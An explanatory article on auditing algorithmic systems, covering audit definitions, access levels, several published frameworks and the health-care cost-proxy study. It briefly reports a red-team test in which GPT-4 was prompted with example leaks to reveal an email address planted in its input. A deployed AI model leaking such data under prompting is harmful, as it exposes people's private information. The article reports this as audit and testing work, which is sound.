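# Auditing algorithms stage by stage: how decisions are traced and explained, and how their effects are measured

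## What is an algorithm audit, and what can be checked at each stage?

An algorithm is a defined procedure for turning inputs into an output. Companies and public offices use algorithms to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, which job applicant gets an interview and which news item appears at the top of a feed. An algorithm audit is a structured examination of such a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria.

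The word "audit" came into computing with two meanings. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment on discrimination. Researchers might send out identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. Government economists developed the original studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024). In accounting, an audit is a broad inspection of whether an organisation has followed the rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the two separate names in *Examining the Black Box* (2020). A "bias audit" is a narrow test of one hypothesis about a system's inputs and outputs, while a "regulatory inspection" covers the whole system and the people around it, and usually needs the owner's cooperation.

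People still use the term "algorithm audit" loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do related work, and found that audits "remain poorly defined". Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) and kept the 58 that extend auditing to how the parts of an AI system fit together. Nearly two thirds of those proposed their own approach instead of applying an existing one. The three researchers also looked at aerospace for comparison, where an audit needs an independent outside auditor, a set standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault (a failure of the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft). Much of what is called an AI audit lacks at least one of these.

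### Audits, tests, certificates and assessments

The standards body ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the audit criteria. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives this definition and notes that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. Auditors of management systems can use ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), now in its fourth edition, but auditors of algorithms have no common manual of that standing.

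An audit differs from general scrutiny because it judges a system against set criteria. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe an audit as a comparison of a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about external audits, requiring them to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. By that standard, much published research on biased systems is not an audit, even when its findings are useful.

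Audits share methods with several related activities, some of which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defines in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. Performance testing measures a system against quantitative requirements fixed in advance. An auditor uses test results as evidence, but may also read the documentation, interview developers and watch how staff treat the system's output. In certification, an independent body attests that a product or organisation has met a standard. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate but does not have to lead to one. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that an organisation can audit itself for purely internal purposes.

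In an impact assessment, the organisation that wants a system tries to anticipate, before using it, what it might do to people. Raji and colleagues note that these assessments are more open-ended than most audits. In Canada's version, officials complete an online questionnaire about the stakes of the decision and the vulnerability of the people affected, and the resulting risk level determines what else they must do. The term is easily confused with "impact audit", in which the auditor examines the effects of outputs that the system has already produced.

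### Who audits, and what they can see

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, and an independent outsider carries out a third-party audit. Writers disagree about what to call a firm hired to do the audit. Hartmann and colleagues call a consultancy under contract to the developer a "second party", and reserve "third party" for people with no contract, including researchers, journalists, regulators and affected communities. Raji and colleagues use "second party" for the other side of a contract, such as a public body that has a product checked before buying it, and "third party" for an ostensibly independent organisation engaged to do the audit. They add that oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing, although it has exposed many of the worst failures. ISO's 2024 standard on asset management allows an outside firm to conduct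 an internal audit on the organisation's behalf.

One consultant's report could therefore carry any of the three labels. Raji and colleagues conclude that the specific arrangement matters more than the label, so readers need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who controlled publication. Some proposals would set rules for these arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work.

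Auditors also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes intermediate levels between the two, and adds "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead includes source code in white-box access, but typically not training data. An auditor who reports "white-box access" should therefore specify whether it included the source code.

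Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. These positions are compatible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how far into a model it could see. They found that the value of further access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

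One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the classifier's internals. In another task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to catch the substitution. Access to the internals was decisive there. The classifiers were very simple, and those in the first task had only five input features, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a real agency's system. Still, auditors who trust the answers can do a lot to measure a disparity without access to the internals, but they need that access if they suspect the answers are false.

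### Mittelstadt's scheme

*Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, a short article by Brent Mittelstadt (2016), contains a widely cited division of the auditor's work. It discusses search engines, social media feeds and targeted advertisements that choose content to fit a profile of the user. Mittelstadt argued that political debate requires people to meet views other than their own and to be able to question the basis of a claim. A system that filters by profile narrows what each person sees and hides the reasons for the selection. He proposed that citizens might have a right to know how such systems influence them, and that the companies running the systems would then have a duty to audit them.

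Mittelstadt distinguished functionality audits, code audits and impact audits. In a functionality audit, the auditor works out how the system reaches its decisions, well enough to predict the result for a new input and to explain a past result, such as why the system classified a particular input as it did. He accepted that a list of the features that affected the decision might be enough of an explanation.

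He expected less from a code audit, which is a review of the source code. Large teams write this kind of software over many years, and working out its logic can take more labour and expertise than anyone can spare. Some bias also appears only when the code processes particular data, so someone who read only the code would miss it.

Impact auditing examines the types, severity and prevalence of the effects of an algorithm's outputs. Much of the auditing that Mittelstadt surveyed was of this kind, because outsiders could seldom obtain or interpret a system's workings. An impact audit can reveal an effect without explaining it. For example, Amazon's customers can detect personalised pricing by sharing time-stamped prices for the same product, but they cannot learn from the comparison why the prices differ or why only some of them pay more.

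Developers can also verify how a system functions while they build it, and Mittelstadt names three points at which they can prove something:

- **Definition:** that the algorithm is mathematically correct.
- **Implementation:** that the code correctly carries out the defined algorithm, according to its specification.
- **Configuration:** that the settings suit the particular task and give accurate results.

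The last of these, a good configuration, can be supported by trials on data but not strictly proved. A proof that a sorting procedure works covers every possible list, whereas accuracy on a task depends on future cases. Mittelstadt also thought that an auditor of functionality should assume the algorithm was correctly defined and implemented. Later auditors have assumed less. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics in which outside researchers, with the company's help, checked whether its code correctly implemented its own fairness test.

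Users will not report most failures of a personalised feed, and Mittelstadt explains why by comparing it with a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still tell that a car has failed when it will not start, though finding out why takes a mechanic. Diagnosing an inaccurate profile also takes a specialist, but the user has no reason to call one because the feed still fills with articles. Users see only the articles that the system selected, so they cannot tell a biased selection from a fair one. Many official decisions are similarly hard to judge from the outside. People whom an office picks out for investigation see their own letter, but not the similar applications that were processed without investigation.

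### When nobody wrote the rule

The three points of proof fit best where a programmer wrote the rule that decides cases. In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure that derives the rule from examples. Mittelstadt recognized this difficulty and described such rules as "defined in situ". His example is a neural network that learns to identify dog breeds from hand-labelled pictures. The network builds its classes from whatever characteristics separate the pictures, which may not be the ones a person would use.

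When a system learns its rule from examples, correct software can still produce wrong decisions. Even if a mathematician proves that the training procedure finds the weights that best fit the examples, and a programmer shows that the code runs the procedure faithfully, the rule will be wrong if the examples are wrong. A single bad decision does not prove that there is a fault, because a classifier can work as its makers intended and still misjudge some cases. Rerunning the training may not reveal the reason for a past decision, because some methods use random numbers and produce similar but not identical results from the same data. Mittelstadt warned against mistaking a lack of access or expertise for overwhelming complexity, and he did not conclude that learned systems are impossible to audit.

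An audit of a learned system must therefore also cover two stages missing from Mittelstadt's three points of proof: the training data and the system's purpose. Mittelstadt observed that inaccuracies and prejudices in training data can produce discrimination against entire classes of people. The purpose covers both what the organisation wants the system to do and the measurable quantity it has chosen to stand for that. Mökander and colleagues, drawing on work in safety engineering, report that most serious errors in automated decision-making come from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes.

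The AI system life cycle in DSIT's official guidance starts just as early, with scoping and data gathering. Impact assessments and compliance audits can start at scoping, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement) at the modelling phase, and bias audits at development. Actual impact can be evaluated only once the system is live.

With these additions, an auditor can examine a system at five stages: purpose, data, implementation, configuration and use. Mittelstadt's "definition" is now part of implementation, as the specification against which the auditor compares the code. Later frameworks divide the process into different stages and add further steps.

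### An invented example: the benefits office

Suppose that a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year and cannot investigate them all. It uses a model to choose. For each application the software computes a score:

z = −3 + 1.2 × missing documents + 0.8 × address changes + 0.5 × previous claim

"Previous claim" is 1 if there was one and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1, which the office reads as the chance that the application warrants investigation. The office flags every application with a probability of 0.5 or above, meaning a score of zero or above. A training procedure, not the office's staff, set the numbers in the formula by fitting them to records of past applications.

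One applicant has two missing documents, one change of address and no previous claim. The score is −3 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 0.2, the probability is 0.55, and the office flags the application. An auditor can check something different at each stage.

| Stage | What the office does | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides which applications it wants to find | Whether the aim is lawful and clear, and whether the score measures it |
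| Data | Collects the past records that set the weights | Whether the records are accurate and resemble today's applicants |
| Implementation | Turns the procedure into software | Whether the code computes what the specification requires |
| Configuration | Draws the line at 0.5 | Which errors follow from that line, and who chose it |
| Use | Flags applications and investigates them | Whom the office flags, and what happens to them afterwards |

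In a functionality audit, the auditor would ask why this applicant scored 0.2 and what the model would return for someone with a slightly different file. With white-box access, the auditor could calculate the answer. The missing documents added 2.4 and the address change added 0.8, together just outweighing the starting value of −3. With black-box access, the auditor could only submit made-up applications and see which ones the office flagged. For models with thousands or billions of weights, even full access doesn't answer the question, so auditors use special explanation methods. Mökander and colleagues widen the functionality audit to include why anyone makes such decisions at all. Here, the auditor would ask why the office treats missing paperwork as a sign of something worth investigating.

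A code audit would check whether the software processed this applicant's file as its specification required. The software might have counted a document as missing when it had arrived by post and was waiting for someone to scan it, or counted one missing form twice. With one missing document instead of two, the score falls to −1 and the application goes through. But even error-free code could flag the application by mistake if the weights came from poor records.

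In an impact audit, the auditor would ask whether the flag stopped the applicant's payment during the investigation, for how long, and whether the rent went unpaid as a result. The answers show the type and severity of the effect on one person. To measure prevalence, the auditor has to examine the other applications from that year, count how many people the office flagged without good reason, and check whether they came disproportionately from one group.

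## How do the proposed frameworks organise an audit?

Besides knowing what to check at each stage, an auditor needs to know where to start, which documents to request and who must act on the findings. Several groups have published procedures that settle these points. They differ most in whether the audit takes place while a team is still building the system, after its release, or at intervals throughout its life.

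### SMACTR, an audit before release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit procedure for a company's own staff to follow before launching a product. It is called SMACTR, after its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, observed that outsiders usually examine a system only after it has begun to affect people, and can rarely see the training data. Internal auditors can start earlier and can advise the company to drop the project.

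The paper follows an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. It has two clients. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

In the scoping step, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles that the product must meet. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which lists possible harms and how severe they would be in this setting. Under the framework, an internal board should discuss the review and hear from independent experts and marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that the developers share. This step involves little testing, since its purpose is to decide which harms the audit will investigate.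 The worst outcome considered is an excluded or annoyed customer for the photo booth, and the death of a child or the break-up of a family for the screening tool.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is building which part, chart the development process and the engineering system, and review any records of earlier versions. They also interview the staff, because a choice of dataset or performance measure that is sensible on its own can clash with another team's choice. Some of these choices are moral decisions even if the paperwork records them as technical, such as accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer abused children. From the interviews and records, the auditors begin a list of possible failures and decide which to test first. The smile detector might fail autistic customers, or people from cultures with other customs about smiling. False alarms from the screening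 tool could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case could leave a child in danger.

For artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of the documents that the product team should already have. The two most important are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and whom it covers. If either is missing, the auditors can draft it themselves or require the team to write it. The gaps help the auditors decide where to test. Company X builds the smile detector from CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities. CelebA's datasheet shows a fair balance of women and men, but about 78% of the people are 45 or younger. The model card warns that a client might mistake a smile for happiness.

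In the testing step, the auditors try to make the system fail. They show the smile detector pictures chosen to confuse it, and find that it works less well for groups with few pictures in the data. They run the screening tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. This step produces the test results and a chart that rates each risk to the company's principles as high, medium or low. Both products put privacy at risk, since the screening tool uses records about children and the smile detector uses faces.

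During reflection, auditors and engineers write a plan together for reducing the risks. The auditors also assemble a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. They summarise the file in a report for the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the product. Company X could release the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces, treating a smile as a pose and not a feeling, and leaving the automatic shutter off until the customer switches it on. The company might have to delay the screening tool, and might cancel it.

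Company X is imaginary, so these outcomes illustrate the procedure but do not show that it improves real products. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close different groups' error rates must be for a classifier to be acceptable, so two audit teams could get the same results from the same tests and give opposite advice about release. The authors also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the employer they are examining.

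### Ranking failures before release

The list of failures in SMACTR comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. A failure mode is a way that part of a design can go wrong. The team lists the failure modes for each part of the design, with their causes and effects, and scores them. It then changes the design to address the worst ones and scores them again.

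In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability. The detectability score can confuse newcomers because a 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores, giving a number between 1 and 1,000. The invented benefits office might produce this table before switching its model on.

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
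|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past investigators mostly checked people who moved often, so the model gives address changes too much weight | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |
| Documents waiting for a scan count as missing | 7 | 6 | 4 | 168 |
| A wrong setting flags every application and stops all payments | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The software crashes when a date is blank | 3 | 8 | 1 | 24 |

The scanning problem would come first on severity and likelihood alone, with 42 against 35 for the address changes. Detectability reverses the order, because the office will not find the skew if it tests its model on the same skewed records it used for training. The office could instead investigate a random sample of applications before launch, which would not correct the weights but would make the fault much easier to see. If the detectability score fell from 9 to 3, the product of the three scores would fall to 105, and the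 scanning problem would move to the top of the list.

The SMACTR risk chart combines only severity and likelihood, and auditors estimate likelihood partly from how often a failure appears in their own tests. A failure that those tests cannot detect could therefore get a low rating. Adding detectability helps, but the numbers are still judgements, and multiplying them can mislead. For example, stopping every payment is the worst event in the table but scores only 40. A careful team would also review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

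The method also covers only failures that someone has thought of. Raji and colleagues recommend adding open "what if" questions, and they note that critics blamed governance based only on risk for missing the 2008 financial crisis. The practice of starting from risks has nonetheless spread, including to the medical algorithmic audit, a 2022 procedure for clinical AI.

### Auditing against declared principles

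SMACTR ends with a decision about release, although further testing is recommended afterwards. Mökander and colleagues wanted auditing to continue throughout a system's life. In their ethics-based auditing, an auditor assesses whether an organisation's or system's past or present behaviour is consistent with stated principles. The procedure combines the three kinds of audit in Mittelstadt's scheme and uses the results of each to inform the next version of the system.

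At the benefits office, an impact audit might find that people are losing payments because their documents are still waiting in the post room. A functionality audit would trace the flags to the count of missing documents and examine why the office uses that count. The office might then change the specification so that a document counts from the day it arrives. A code audit would check the new software, and another impact audit would find out whether the wrongful flags had stopped. Managers remain responsible for the repair, while the auditor verifies their claims about it and checks that the records are good enough to answer questions from a regulator or an applicant.

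Mökander and colleagues give seven criteria for a workable audit procedure. It should cover both the system and its surroundings, leave a record that others can trace, and tie breaches to proportionate sanctions. It should also fit the organisation's strategy and incentives, rely on discussion between auditor and developer, continue over time, and lead to redesign. They doubt that any organisation will meet all seven at once.

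The most debatable part of the proposal is that the organisation may choose the principles. In its favour, the literature contains more than six definitions of fairness, and some cannot be satisfied together, so an auditor cannot demand all of them. An organisation that publishes its choice at least gives other people something to contest. But it could also choose principles that are easy to satisfy. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) raise this doubt in *Pragmatic auditing* about SMACTR, where the company also sets its own standard. They think it debatable whether such an audit can discover if a system is really ethical. Mökander and colleagues limit the problem by treating ethics-based auditing as an addition to the law. For example, the benefits office would still have to obey a ban on discrimination if it left fairness out of its principles.

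Continuous auditing also has a practical advantage. Laboratory tests reveal little about how a system will behave with new data in a new setting, and a company can prepare for a test it knows is coming. Mökander and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust emissions during official tests. Repeated checks on a system in ordinary use make such evasion harder, but they cost more, and small companies find the cost hardest to bear.

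### One model with many uses

The benefits office uses its one model for a single purpose, but a large language model can be built into thousands of products whose purposes its developer does not know in advance. Such a model learns to generate text from an enormous body of writing. Auditors can examine little of its purpose or impact until someone builds a particular product with it. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a later paper by Mökander and other colleagues, therefore divides the task among three audits.

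A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditors review how it manages quality and risk, assemble a chronological record of how it built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible for what. They need extensive access to documents, premises and staff.

A model audit takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. The auditors need access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's wider affairs. The paper suggests testing at least four properties: performance, robustness to unusual inputs, how easily someone could extract private training data, and truthfulness. It gives TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects, as one way to measure truthfulness, but warns that a high score would not guarantee true answers in a specialised field.

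An application audit examines a product built on the model. In the "functionality" part, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and whether the model's developer permits this use. (Mittelstadt uses the same word for how a system reaches its decisions.) In the impact part, they assess the product's likely effects before release and monitor its actual effects afterwards. Auditors often need access only to inputs, outputs and public documents.

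Suppose the benefits office buys a language model to summarise applicants' letters. A governance auditor would examine how the supplier handles reports of errors, and a model auditor would measure how often the model invents facts. An application auditor at the office would check whether invented facts in the summaries led staff to investigate the wrong people. The audits depend on each other's results. The application auditor has to know the model's limits, the supplier needs the office's record of errors to improve the model, and the governance auditor checks that the supplier has a way to receive and use that record.

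*Auditing large language models* proposes obligatory governance and model audits for every developer, but only selective audits of applications. Although harm occurs in the application, the paper argues that some faults, such as badly chosen training data, are best dealt with upstream. It also acknowledges that a model audit cannot settle what counts as unjust discrimination, because the meaning varies with the setting and the country. Auditors are best able to recognise discrimination in applications, where the proposal makes an audit least certain.

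### Four later designs

Later frameworks give more detailed instructions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) but does not treat it as its official position. The checklist begins with a model card and a map that places the model within the wider software and the office's decision process. Dozens of questions follow, most of them tied to articles of EU data protection law. They cover the purpose, the origin of the data, the error rates and a person's ability to intervene. Some concern the cut-off values, which in the benefits office would include the line at 0.5.

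She describes bias as part of a cycle. People turn the world into data by choosing a population and a sample and recording variables. A model finds patterns in the data and makes predictions, which lead to decisions, and those decisions change the world from which the next data are collected. Bias can enter at every step. In the benefits office, this year's investigations could become next year's training records, so a group that the office investigates too often might look more suspicious each year. An auditor who examined only the model would miss the earlier decisions that started this pattern.

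After the bias tests, the auditor can add an adversarial audit, which collects evidence from outside, for instance by interviewing users or creating fake profiles. Galdon Clavell recommends it for high-risk systems and as a way to check what the developers reported. The audit then produces an internal report on the problems and repairs, a public report, and periodic updates.

The checklist is thorough, but many of its questions take a yes or no answer. Raji and colleagues had advised against such questions because they can turn an audit into box-ticking, and suggested asking engineers to describe what they do. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that an audit of an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Her checklist partly makes up for this because it includes a question about whether the organisation compared the system with other options.

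Benbouzid and colleagues adapted their procedure from audits of ordinary information systems. It has planning, fieldwork and reporting phases. During planning, the auditor divides the system's life into four steps: formalisation (stating the problem and the requirements), data management, model management and deployment. Each step has an owner, required documents and quality checks, and at critical points someone must decide whether the work continues. The auditor chooses which steps to examine and selects matching questions from a list based on one by the European Commission. During fieldwork, the auditor compares the system with its specification and adds tests if the developers' tests look inadequate. In the report, the auditor states when the next audit should happen.

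The researchers tried this on two real projects. In one, a model recommended settings for a safety component to engineers, who made the final choice. The auditors found that the screen did not show clearly how uncertain the recommendations were. They suggested logging the engineers' choices and sometimes shuffling the order of the recommendations, to find out whether the engineers simply picked the top one. The other project was GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if a camera detects an expression of pain. That audit came too early, because the team had not yet produced enough records on its data and models. The audit of the safety component came rather late, when some of the data and models were no longer available.

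Both pilots support starting early and returning often. Benbouzid and colleagues also coloured in the steps they had examined on a diagram, as a rough measure of how much of the system the audit covered. This would be useful to readers of an audit report, although the colouring shows only that someone examined a step. In the safety component project, the auditors left out data management because the company had already examined it, so they would also have missed any fault the company had overlooked there.

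Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefer the word "assurance" to "audit". They say an audit usually judges results after release and looks for violations, whereas assurance also covers the process, continues throughout development and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other writers call this auditing, and it does fit the broad definition. By "third party" they mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this could include people in another department of the same company.

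Their framework has four parts. A table assigns responsibilities to everyone involved at each stage, and the assessor uses a set of interview questions to find out whether each person met theirs. A second table, the maturity matrix, describes good practice for each stage and provides a scale for judging the process and its results. The fourth part is a template for a report with recommendations. The researchers tested the framework on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experienced practitioners. They report early signs that the framework is usable and helps find problems specific to each system. The evidence is thin because the people who designed the framework also carried out both trials, and the practitioners judged how useful it seemed without running an audit themselves. The trials also didn't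 test whether a better process leads to better outcomes, which the researchers treat as a widely accepted premise.

None of these procedures specifies how bad a measured result must be to count as a problem. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) is meant to fill this gap. Eticas, an auditing company, lists 70 risks in 10 categories and links them to 18 outside frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, at least 74 such lists already exist, and almost all of them only name the risks. The Eticas method goes from a named risk to a test, a measured rate, a severity score from 0 to 5 and a grade from A to E.

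The worked example for the Eticas scale tests whether GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, leaks email addresses. A tester puts an address into the text the model is reading and tries to make the model reveal it. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when it had no example of a leak to imitate, 51% after one example and 84% after three. These rates have severities of 1, 4 and 5. The worst result determines the grade, so the model gets an E, with a note that the weakness appeared in more than one test. The average of the three rates, 45%, would have hidden how much the model's protection weakened after a single example.

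The severity of a given leak rate depends on the kind of leak. Repeating an address from the training data reaches the top severity at a rate of 30%, while repeating an address a user has just entered reaches it at 60%. Eticas is stricter about training data because the person whose address leaks does not know that the model holds it.

This example shows how a test result leads to a verdict more explicitly than anything else in these frameworks. However, the rates come from a published benchmark of an old model, not an audit of a product in use, and the authors call the severity thresholds a first attempt. Eticas also keeps the thresholds for most other risks private, so another auditor could repeat the email test and check its grade, but could not do the same for most of the listed risks.

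| Framework | Purpose | Data and model | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galdon Clavell | Written purpose, legal basis, comparison with other options | Origin of data, error rates, cut-off values, bias tests | Human intervention, complaints, optional evidence from outside | Internal, public and follow-up reports |
| Benbouzid and colleagues | Specification with a named owner | Documents, versions and quality checks for each step | Impact assessment with data from the live system | Recommendations and a date or trigger for the next audit |
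| Kim and colleagues | Interviews about the value the system should bring | Interviews checked against data, models and experiments | Questions for users and affected people, review of monitoring | Assessment against good practice, with recommendations |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Choice of relevant risks | Tests with measured rates and severity thresholds | The same kind of test on the live system | Grade from A to E |

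### Failures between the parts

All these frameworks divide a system into steps, layers or risks, which can hide faults in how the parts interact. Davis and colleagues begin their review of system integration audits with the Boeing 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Later analyses found that Boeing had updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and that pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Testing the software or the pilots' general competence separately could have missed the danger, because it arose from how the two worked together.

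The benefits office could have a less dramatic failure of the same type. Suppose the post room scans documents within five working days, as promised, the software correctly counts the documents on file, and the model is accurate when files are complete. Each would pass a separate audit. But the office computes scores after two days, when some documents may still be waiting to be scanned. This could have happened to both documents missing from the file of the applicant flagged with a score of 0.2. With them on file, the score would have been −2.2 and the probability about 0.10.

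Davis and colleagues distinguish three places where an auditor should look for such problems. Parts of one system can fit together badly, as they do here. A system can also fit badly into its surroundings, for example if staff treat a flag as proof of fraud when it is only a reason to look further. And one AI system can depend on another, as the scoring model would if it used summaries from a language model the office had bought. These dependencies can break without any fault in the purchased model, in ways that no test of its answers would predict. For example, Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's model Claude, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts.

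An integration audit adds checks on the connections between parts. Auditors can test compatibility, such as whether two programs use the same data format, and completeness, such as whether every kind of case has a place in the process. They can also examine oversight, meaning who has the authority to overrule the system and whether they use that authority. Some auditors draw fault trees, diagrams that trace how an error in one part could spread to others. In the benefits office, an auditor who followed a single application from the letterbox to the payment would find the two-day gap.

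Of the 58 documents in the review, only six assess compatibility, five assess completeness and four assess oversight. Many describe an audit as system-wide but measure only the model. For example, researchers who set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches).

The review also gives reason to doubt that the frameworks are mature. Most of the documents (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an approach, and the whole set contains more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess. Fewer than one in twenty refers to an established standard, so two organisations that follow different proposals could each report a successful audit without having checked the same things. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and in most of those several people share the job, many of whom also helped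 to build the system.

These figures describe only the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues selected, not AI auditing in general. They searched the databases in November 2024, so the review includes *Pragmatic auditing* but not the assurance framework or the Eticas taxonomy, which came later. They did not judge whether the audits achieved their aims. They base their claim that integration audits would prevent failures mainly on the record of aerospace, where such audits are compulsory, and on the reasoning that testing one part cannot reveal a fault in the connection between two parts.

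Access is the greatest practical obstacle. Only about a quarter of the documents involve outside suppliers, and developers of general-purpose models rarely work with the companies that build on them to trace a risk from end to end. The benefits office can test the summaries it receives, but it may never learn that its supplier has changed the model. Davis and colleagues cite 2025 research that maps AI supply chains as networks, with a node for each component and the organisation behind it. An auditor could use such a map to find every office whose decisions depend on a changed model.

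## What can be verified before a system is used?

Before launch, an auditor has no live decisions to review and starts by checking what the model predicts. Organisations often want to know something that their records do not contain, so developers train the model on a recorded substitute, called a proxy label. The benefits office wants to find applications that warrant investigation, but its files show only what past investigators wrote down. If the two differ, the office can select the wrong people even if it does everything else correctly.

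### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested a proxy label in American health care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

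The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified the patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The approach is based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developers used the cost of care as a proxy for need. They left race out of the inputs.

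Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, which outsiders seldom get. They asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score, H is a measure of health and E means the average, the score is free of this kind of bias when

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

They also compared cost instead of health, and the algorithm did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only how well the model predicted cost, the label it was trained on, would have approved it. But the algorithm failed on health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black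 patients also had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

Both results can be true because Black patients generated, on average, $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care, for example if they lack transport or cannot leave work. The researchers also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of distrust among patients. A model that accurately predicts spending will underestimate how ill people are if they receive less care.

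To estimate the consequences, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These are shares of the selected group. They do not mean that nearly half of all Black patients would get help.)

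The simulation uses illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. To see what a different label could achieve in practice, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
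|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group then accounted for less of the total spending, which might matter to an insurer whose main aim is to cut costs.

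Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily produce that difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the maker and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

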